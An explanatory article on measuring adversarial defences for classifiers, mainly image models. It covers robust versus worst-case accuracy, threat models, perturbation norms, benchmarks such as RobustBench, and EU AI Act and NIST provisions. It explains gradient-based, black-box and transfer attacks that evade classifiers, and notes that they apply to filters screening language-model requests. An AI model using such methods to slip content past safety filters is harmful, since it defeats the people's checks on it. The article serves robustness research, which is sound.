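# Measuring adversarial defences by accuracy on adversarial inputs, and the limits of that measure

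## What accuracy on adversarial inputs measures

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning classifier correct on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make it err. Researchers usually measure a defence by robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an evaluator has attacked all of them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the same measure works for malware detectors, spam filters, and the filters that screen requests to language models.

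Accuracy on adversarial inputs has a poor record as a measure of defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect", and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation. Evaluation is difficult partly because the measure depends, by definition, on which attacks the evaluator chose to run.

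### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of $k$ labels. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, $x$ is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and the correct label $y$ is a digit from 0 to 9. A neural network uses its parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) to compute a probability for each label, and returns the most probable label.

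The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on one input. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over many examples.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter or pixel changes. Training uses the gradient for the parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient for the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

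A small calculation shows why moving uphill is so effective. Suppose the loss has a slope of size 0.01 at each of the 784 pixels, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. If every change goes in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about 784 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.78. If the attacker picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.03. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples exist mainly because many tiny aligned changes, across enough pixels, add up to a large change in the output, even in a linear model.

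### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limit is usually a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of two panda pictures that look identical to a person, though the network labels only one of them "Panda".

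Early work came from both computer security and image recognition. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to alter malicious PDF files until detectors no longer flagged them. The detectors included neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the deep networks that had just taken over image recognition. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

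$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to find an approximate solution. For every network they studied and every image they tried, this produced an adversarial example with a barely visible change.

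Szegedy and colleagues' most useful result for measuring a defence is their comparison of adversarial changes with random noise. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy random noise fairly well and still fail completely on much smaller changes chosen to fool it. They also found that adversarial examples carry over between networks. Examples made for one MNIST network caused a 20.3% error rate on a smaller network, which had made no errors under larger random noise.

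Goodfellow and colleagues then made the attack cheap. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a network with an ordinary error rate of around 1% got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong.

### Three families of defence

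Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, the error rate on new one-step examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a min-max problem, which most later work has adopted:

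$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For one labelled image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause, and the attacker tries to find it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of that loss over images from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is over the model's parameters, which the trainer chooses to make this average as low as possible. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions.

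A low enough inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed change to an image can make the classifier err on it. With cross-entropy, a maximum below 0.69 is enough, because it means that more than half the probability stays on the correct label. But computing the inner maximum for a large network is usually intractable, so trainers substitute the loss that some attack reaches, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps. The loss that training reduces can therefore be lower than the inner maximum.

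Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy against their strongest attacks of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64% when the attacker had no access to the network and had to use adversarial examples made for another one, so neither CIFAR-10 figure means much without a description of the attacker.

Purification puts a cleaning step in front of an unchanged classifier $f$. If $g$ is the cleaner, for instance a model that removes noise from pictures, the defended system is $f(g(x))$. The cleaner is meant to remove the attacker's changes and keep the content of the picture. An evaluator has to attack $g$ and $f$ together, since a real attacker would face both.

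Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, which complicates how accuracy is counted. Evaluators can count a rejected adversarial example as a success because it has done no harm, but the detector also rejects some legitimate inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) points out that the choice of rejection threshold can lower accuracy on unaltered data. A detector that rejected everything would stop every adversarial example, but it would be useless because it would also reject every legitimate input.

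Of the three families, only adversarial training is among the classes of defence that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted as having proved resilient. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two other such classes, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which both come with mathematical proofs. Detection is not on the list. Researchers have bypassed ten detection methods, and later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. The taxonomy mentions purification only in passing, as a denoising step within a smoothing method.

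### Clean, robust and worst-case accuracy

Take a test set of $n$ labelled inputs $(x_i, y_i)$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{Clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

For robust accuracy, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the evaluator ran, and let $a(x_i)$ be the altered input that attack $a$ returned, within the budget:

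$$\text{Robust}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ f(a(x_i))=y_i \ \text{for every } a\in\mathcal{A}\big]$$

Worst-case accuracy replaces the attacks that someone ran with every change that the budget allows:

$$\text{Worst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

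Every attack's output is one of the allowed changes, and so is no change at all. An input that passes the worst-case test must therefore pass the other two, which gives

$$\text{Worst} \ \le\ \text{Robust}(\mathcal{A}) \ \le\ \text{Clean}$$

A buyer or regulator wants to know the left-hand number, but an evaluation by attack measures the middle one. Adding another attack to $\mathcal{A}$ can only lower the middle number or leave it unchanged.

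Some papers report distances instead. For each input, an attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err, and the paper gives the mean or median size of these changes. The same problem arises, because the smallest change an attack finds may be larger than the smallest one that exists.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable on one input, because the evaluator can produce the altered picture and anyone can check that the classifier gets it wrong. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that a failed attack cannot guarantee that the space around the input is free of adversarial examples, and that a stronger attack might find one.

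Checking every allowed change is infeasible. If an attacker can raise or lower each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by one grey level, or leave it unchanged, there are up to $3^{784}$ possible images, a number with 375 digits. Random sampling helps little. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

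Gradient attacks work far better than random search, but the loss has many local maxima, and an attack may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the local maxima it reached had similar loss values. This is decent evidence that PGD was getting close to the highest loss possible on those networks, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist.

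In other cases, the attack in use missed many adversarial inputs. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested a classifier adversarially trained on MNIST and found that its robust accuracy was more than 22 percentage points lower under a new attack than the same classifier's accuracy under PGD. The paper presents its own results as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

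Measured accuracy can also depend on which code library is used to run the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one variant of PGD scored 90.9% on this measure in one library and 26% in another. Someone who used the weaker version would have overestimated the robustness of the defences they tested.

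The worst case can be found for some simple models. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) uses an exact solver to determine whether any allowed change to an input alters a decision tree's output. The time this takes grows steeply with the depth and number of trees, and such exact checks are not generally possible for state-of-the-art neural networks. Evaluators of those networks instead use attacks, or proofs that cover only some of the inputs.

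### A ten-image example

Suppose a test set has ten unaltered images. A classifier gets images 1 to 9 right and image 10 wrong. An evaluator runs one attack, attack A, which fools the classifier on images 1 to 4.

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy under attack A | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Attack success rate, correct images only | 4 of 9 | 44% |
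| Attack success rate, all images | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Worst-case accuracy | unknown | 0% to 50% |

Images 5 to 9 survive attack A, so robust accuracy is 50%. Worst-case accuracy is also 50% if those five images have no adversarial examples within the budget, but the result of attack A doesn't rule out a worst-case accuracy of zero.

The two attack success rates differ because papers count image 10 differently. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count only the inputs that the classifier initially gets right, which gives 4 out of 9, or 44%. Gerlach and colleagues get the same rate by dividing adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy and subtracting the result from one (1 − 0.5/0.9). Cinà and colleagues count every input that ends up wrong and divide by the size of the whole dataset, so image 10 counts as a successful attack and the rate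 is 50%.

Mixing up the conventions leads to wrong conclusions. A reader who takes 44% to cover all ten images will infer a robust accuracy of 56%, six points too high. The safe conversion, when the rate covers only the correct images, is

$$\text{Robust} = \text{Clean}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

and it needs the clean accuracy, which is one reason to insist on seeing it. Without it, a success rate can flatter a bad defence. Imagine a defence that damages the classifier so much that it gets images 1 to 4 wrong even when nobody attacks. Attack A then has only images 5 to 9 to work on, and suppose it fails on all five. The success rate on correct images has dropped from 44% to 0%, while robust accuracy is still 50% and clean accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%.

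The word "robust" can also have different meanings. Gerlach and colleagues define a model as robust on an input if no allowed change alters its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Taken literally, this definition adds image 10 to the survivors if the classifier keeps giving it the same wrong label. Adversarial accuracy on the ten images would then be 60%, and the formula would give a success rate of 33%.

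### Who relies on the number

Carlini and colleagues list three purposes for measuring robust accuracy: defending against a real attacker, finding the worst case in a system that must not fail, and tracking how far machine perception is from human perception. An evaluation for a spam filter whose owner keeps the model private will be quite different from one for a car's vision system. Public leaderboards fix the conditions so that results are comparable. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The AttackBench leaderboard, by Cinà and colleagues, ranks the attacks themselves.

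Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it sets no metric, perturbation budget or minimum score. In the European Commission's *Article 15* text, paragraph 5 names adversarial examples and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the paragraph does not mention robustness, so its wording would let a provider declare only clean accuracy. According to the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 15*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

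Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and aimed to help with the missing benchmarks. They also distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which is robustness to unintended changes in the data, such as a shift in the kind of pictures a system receives. Article 15 requires resilience to faults and errors in paragraph 4 and to attacks in paragraph 5, and robust accuracy is relevant only to the attacks.

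In the United States, NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft offers a shared vocabulary of attacks and mitigations to inform later standards and practice guides. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Neither the draft's abstract nor the announcement proposes a way to measure robustness.

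In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because the papers rest on different assumptions and methods. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because a defence also has to hold against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

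## Specify what the attacker may know and change

Robust accuracy is always defined for a particular kind of attacker. The threat model is the evaluator's description of what that attacker wants, knows and may change.

The attacker's goal is the simplest thing to specify. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a defence will usually look better if the evaluator runs only targeted attacks.

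### What the attacker knows

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates four levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the network, its parameters and the details of the defence. A score-based attacker can only send inputs and read the output probabilities, and a decision-based attacker sees only the label. Both are black-box attackers with a limited number of queries. A transfer attacker sends no queries and instead makes adversarial examples for a substitute network, called a surrogate, in the hope that they also fool the target.

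Dong and colleagues ran attacks from these levels on eight CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of five of them when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 ($\varepsilon = 8/255$).

| Classifier | No attack | White-box | Score-based (NES) | Score-based (NAttack) | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
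| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 70.2% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% | 60.0% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for clean and adversarial inputs. JPEG compression is a simple form of purification. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions. The white-box and transferred attacks both use the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD.

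The random self-ensemble ranks first of the five defences under NES but only third under the white-box attack. NES estimates the gradient by sampling the classifier's output at many nearby points, and Dong and colleagues think the random outputs make those estimates useless. NAttack learns which region around the picture is likely to contain adversarial examples, without estimating a gradient. The defence's accuracy was 79.7% under NES and 31 points lower under NAttack, so testing with NES alone would have overstated its accuracy against black-box attackers.

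NAttack, which was limited to 20,000 queries, did about as well as the white-box attack on the other four classifiers, with results at most 3.2 points apart. Keeping the parameters secret therefore did little to protect these classifiers as long as the attacker could query them freely.

### Transferred attacks depend on the surrogate

In the last column of the table, the undefended network surprisingly keeps 70.3% accuracy and does as well as the adversarially trained one, probably because of the surrogate network used to make the adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues made them on the TRADES network (and used the PGD-trained network to attack TRADES itself), because examples from weaker networks rarely fooled the two strongest defences.

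In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transferred attacks in a study of 181 models, using both defended and undefended surrogates. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attacks caused an average error rate of 77% when the surrogate was also undefended, but 21% to 28% when it was defended. An undefended network can therefore look robust only because the adversarial examples were generated on a defended one.

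The pattern reverses on defended classifiers. The 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets had an average accuracy of 87.7% without an attack. The most effective attack from undefended surrogates lowered this to 83.1%, and the most effective from a defended surrogate lowered it to 70.5%, a drop 3.7 times as large. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the corresponding figures were 71.7%, 68.0% and 63.5%. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks of transferred attacks used only undefended surrogates, which made defences look safer than they were.

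How robust the defended surrogate was mattered much less. An evaluator or an attacker can get most of the benefit from any reasonably good defended model in a public collection. The attacker still has to guess whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this guess as a game and estimated that a defender who reveals the answer loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

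### What each norm permits

The evaluator must next specify which changes the attacker may make. Most papers do this with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget, which limits that size. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker can change up to 3,072 values, since there are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Evaluators use the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest change to any single value), the $\ell_2$ norm (the Euclidean length of the whole change) and the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes).

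The table shows what a common budget for each norm allows, with values scaled from 0 to 1 and changes given in levels out of 255.

| Norm | Budget | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 8 levels each | 8 levels on one value |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | about 2 levels each | about 128 levels on one value |
| $\ell_1$ | 12 | about 1 level each | the full 255 levels on 12 values |

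None of these three sets contains another. A change of 8 levels to every value is within the $\ell_\infty$ budget, but its $\ell_2$ length is 1.74, over three times the $\ell_2$ budget, and its $\ell_1$ size is 96, eight times the $\ell_1$ budget. Turning a few black values white is within the $\ell_1$ budget but exceeds the other two. A defence that is robust to every change within one budget may therefore fail against some changes within another.

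Attacks produce different patterns of change under different norms. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues compared the changes that several attack algorithms found. Under $\ell_1$ the changes were sparse, mostly concentrated on a few values, and under $\ell_\infty$ they were dense, with nearly all values changed by similar amounts. The algorithm and the loss also affected the pattern, which is one reason to run more than one attack for each norm.

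But an $\ell_1$ attack doesn't have to be sparse to succeed against an undefended network. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the $\ell_1$ budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. In 18 combinations of attack, undefended network and dataset, a cap of 32 levels or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, while the largest single change typically fell by about 80%.

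### Why one budget is not enough

Suppose an evaluator finds the smallest change to each test image that makes the classifier err. An image that is already misclassified needs a change of size zero. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of images that need a change larger than $\varepsilon$. This share equals clean accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$ and falls as the budget grows.

Two such curves can cross. Suppose two defences are tested on ten images. Defence A classifies nine correctly when there is no attack, but a change of 3 levels is enough to fool it on four of those, and a change of 20 levels on the other five. Defence B classifies only eight correctly, but fooling it on any of them takes a change of 10 levels. A then leads by 90% to 80% with no attack, B leads by 80% to 50% at a budget of 5 levels, and A leads by 50% to 0% at 15 levels. Readers shown only the results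 at 5 levels would conclude that B is the more robust defence, while readers shown only those at 15 would conclude that B is worthless.

Dong and colleagues found the same double crossing in real defences in 2019. These are their white-box results for PGD adversarial training and TRADES on CIFAR-10:

| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Levels out of 255 | PGD adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
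| 0 | 0 | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| 0.031 | 8 | 48.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.05 | 13 | lower | higher |
| 0.15 | 38 | higher | lower |

Accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of about 0.030 for PGD training and 0.037 for TRADES. The two accuracy curves first cross somewhere below 8 levels, which matters in practice because someone who expects few attacks may prefer the classifier with the higher clean accuracy. The second crossing matters less because both networks were trained against changes of 8 levels, and changes several times larger may start to alter what a picture shows.

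Testing at a single budget also favours defences trained for that budget. One of the eight classifiers, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, was trained for changes of up to 2 levels. Its accuracy under the same white-box attack at 8 levels was 34.3%, which is a poor measure of how well it handles the smaller changes it was designed for.

Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification for the usual budgets and found none. The reason they did find, that the true label should stay the same within the budget, would support many other values too. They recommend reporting the smallest harmful change for each image instead of accuracy at a preset budget. This also identifies the images on which a classifier is weakest. The same measurements give the full curve of accuracy against budget, so an evaluator can easily publish both.

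These measurements take more work than a single test. Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that succeeds. Others work within a fixed budget, so Dong and colleagues repeated the search for each image, raising or lowering the budget until they found the smallest one at which the attack succeeded. Both kinds of attack can miss a smaller change, so the true worst-case curve may be lower at every budget above zero.

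### When the change is of another kind

Researchers usually train a defence against one kind of change to the input, and public rankings have tended to test only a few kinds. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes leaderboards for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks and common corruptions, which are natural damage such as noise or blur. A high rank on the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard does not show how well a defence resists an $\ell_1$ attack.

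Shirian and colleagues recently compared defended networks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_1$ budget of 4. Their strongest attack on these networks fooled one trained against $\ell_1$ changes on 8.65% of the images it had classified correctly, and one trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes on 28.5%. Counting the images each network misclassified without an attack, robust accuracy was about 80% for the first and 64% for the second, though the second had higher clean accuracy (90% against 87%). The two networks have different architectures, so training may not explain the whole gap. But every cap on the size of single changes cut the attack's success on the $\ell_\infty$-trained network by more than 5%, even a cap of 64 levels. That fits a network that has learned to resist small changes everywhere but is still vulnerable to large ones in a few places.

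Liang and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which an $\ell_1$ attack reduced two networks to 0% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One network had been trained against $\ell_2$ changes and the other against changes measured by a perceptual distance, which compares pictures by how another neural network represents them. The designers of perceptual training had hoped that it would also protect against unseen attacks. The attack's budget was very generous, though, at 1,200, nearly five times the largest that Shirian and colleagues used on ImageNet.

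Talluri, an independent researcher working alone, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench $\ell_\infty$ ranking under several norms (*AUTO-ART*, 2026). Robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points below the $\ell_\infty$ figure when averaged over the norms, and 23.5 points below it under the worst norm. The direction agrees with the other studies, but the sizes are hard to use because Talluri lists several budgets for each norm, from 0.01 to 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, and doesn't say which ones the two averages are based on. The abstract also gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, while the results section gives 11.2.

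Norms cover only changes that an attacker adds to individual input values. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that place fog, snow or a striped texture over a picture, and others that warp it or alter its JPEG encoding. Each attack searches for the most damaging form of its change. The team trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks, and tested how well the protection carried over to other attacks.

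Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are difficult to average. For each attack $A$, Kang and colleagues therefore divided a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ itself had reached, over six sizes of change:

$$\text{Score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}^{*}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

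A score of 100 means the model does as well against an attack as models trained on that attack. The score for unforeseen attacks is the average over six attacks not included in training against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes.

Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4 levels raised the $\ell_\infty$ score from 7.3 to 72.1 and the unforeseen score from 14.0 to 42.3, so some of the protection carried over to unforeseen attacks. Training against changes of up to 16 levels raised the $\ell_\infty$ score further, to 89.1, but the unforeseen score fell to 37.5 and clean accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 74.5%. Choosing between these two models by $\ell_\infty$ score alone would therefore mean choosing the one with the lower unforeseen score and lower clean accuracy.

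Adding attacks to the training did not help much. The best $\ell_2$-trained model had an unforeseen score of 50.7, and training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ together took twice the compute and reached 50.9. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*.

To measure worst-case performance, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types included the three norms, colour shifts and small displacements of pixels, and no model had trained on all of them. For each attack and strength, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically for that attack.

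The highest average score across attacks was 67.76 out of 100. When each model was scored only on its most damaging attack, the highest score was 3.30. A score is the model's accuracy as a percentage of a reference network's accuracy. The reference network's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Part of that collapse comes from the size of the changes. The strongest attacks in the test used about three times the $\ell_\infty$ budget the models had trained with, and five times the $\ell_2$ budget. Dividing by the reference network's accuracy corrects for some of this, since a stronger attack lowers that accuracy too. The kind of change also matters. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and against one that stretches the picture like rubber, even the best model scored only 38.48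 on average.

Dai and colleagues also found that some ways of improving single-norm results fail in this test. Larger networks tend to do better against the attack they trained on, but smaller ones generalised better here. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst one.

### Whether real attackers work this way

Some researchers think few real attackers fit the standard threat model. Gilmer and colleagues questioned the model in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Kang and colleagues cite for the point that real attackers are not limited to changes with a small norm. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to stay within 8 levels of an original, as long as people can still recognise the content. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also says it is unclear how the standard model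 applies to deployed vision systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify an attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack. This is weak evidence that no such attackers exist, since an attacker who gets past a detector has little reason to publish the method.

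A supporter of the standard test can reply that a defence that fails it must also fail the harder, real test. If attackers may make every small change and many others, worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than it is against the small changes alone. Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Among their undefended models, their $\ell_\infty$- and $\ell_2$-trained models and those with non-adversarial defences, every model with an $\ell_\infty$ score below 10 had an unforeseen score below 25. The best $\ell_2$-trained model had an $\ell_\infty$ score of about 80 and an unforeseen score of about 51.

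The reply works in only one direction, because a defence that passes the small-norm test may still fail a harder one. It also assumes that the real attacker can make all the small changes in the test. Someone who uploads a picture can set every pixel, but the assumption is often false for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in descriptions of network traffic. As *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out, the features of that traffic are highly correlated and constrained, so an attacker can't alter each of them freely. A detector might therefore fail the test only on inputs that no real traffic could produce.

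The same paper, from May 2026, argues that attackers have neither the detector's gradients nor a way to query it, and that simple changes made blindly are the most practical attack. It uses this argument to support its own method over more expensive defences, which is a reason for caution, but the point about access is reasonable for a detector inside a company's network. Fenaux and colleagues take a similar view of image classifiers in general. They call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners keep the parameters secret, and they think rate limits on queries can largely counter black-box attacks. They therefore consider transferred attacks the most realistic threat.

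Secrecy and query limits do reduce the danger, but withholding gradients is a poor defence on its own. Dong and colleagues' results for NAttack show that an attacker with enough queries can do about as much damage as one with full access. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as the paper's gradient-based attack, but would pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. In this view, gradients mainly make the search more efficient. Some real attackers also change pixels on purpose, such as the online advertisers Kang and colleagues describe, who alter their advertisements to get past ad blockers.

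The right threat model therefore depends on the system. For a private classifier with strict query limits, the most informative test uses attacks transferred from surrogate models, including defended ones, and changes that real users could make. The owner can still use white-box accuracy to estimate what would happen if the parameters leaked. For a classifier with published parameters, white-box attacks are part of the realistic threat, because anyone can download the model and compute its gradients.

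## Choose the test data

A defence's robust accuracy depends heavily on the test images. Jung and Szyller trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, separately on photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and attacked each trained network with 20 steps of PGD. CIFAR-100 has as many pictures as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but they are divided into 100 classes instead of 10. ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 classes.

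| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 51.3% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.3% | 28.2% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 41.6% | 18.5% | 45% |

The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that the networks still classified correctly under attack. This share falls from one dataset to the next, but clean accuracy falls faster. Even if the share had been 63% on every dataset, robust accuracy would have been only 36% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet. Most of the gap in robust accuracy therefore arises because the networks classify fewer clean images correctly.

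In these runs, Jung and Szyller altered the labels of 1% of the training images as part of an audit of the defence's weak cases. This made little difference to robust accuracy, which was 49.4% on CIFAR-10 with the labels intact.

Other differences between the runs matter more. The caption of their results table gives a budget of 8/255 for all three datasets, but their appendix gives 4/255 for ImageNet. If the appendix is right, ImageNet had the lowest score under the mildest attack. They also trained for 150 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 but 100 passes on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 can do better on ImageNet than theirs did. Croce and colleagues list one with 25.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD alone. Some of the fall to 18.5% therefore comes from the training rather than the pictures.

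The order of the defences changed too. On CIFAR-10 the best of Jung and Szyller's three adversarially trained networks used MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified images, and scored 52.7%, against 51.3% for Mądry training and 49.8% for TRADES. On ImageNet Mądry training led with 18.5%, against 12.8% for MART and 11.4% for TRADES. The MART and TRADES networks got fewer than 30% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, so the change in order may only mean that their training went badly. Still, someone who had seen only the CIFAR-10 results would have picked MART, which did worse than Mądry training on that ImageNet test.

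### The best scores so far

In spring 2026, these were the top scores on RobustBench:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.5% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.71% |
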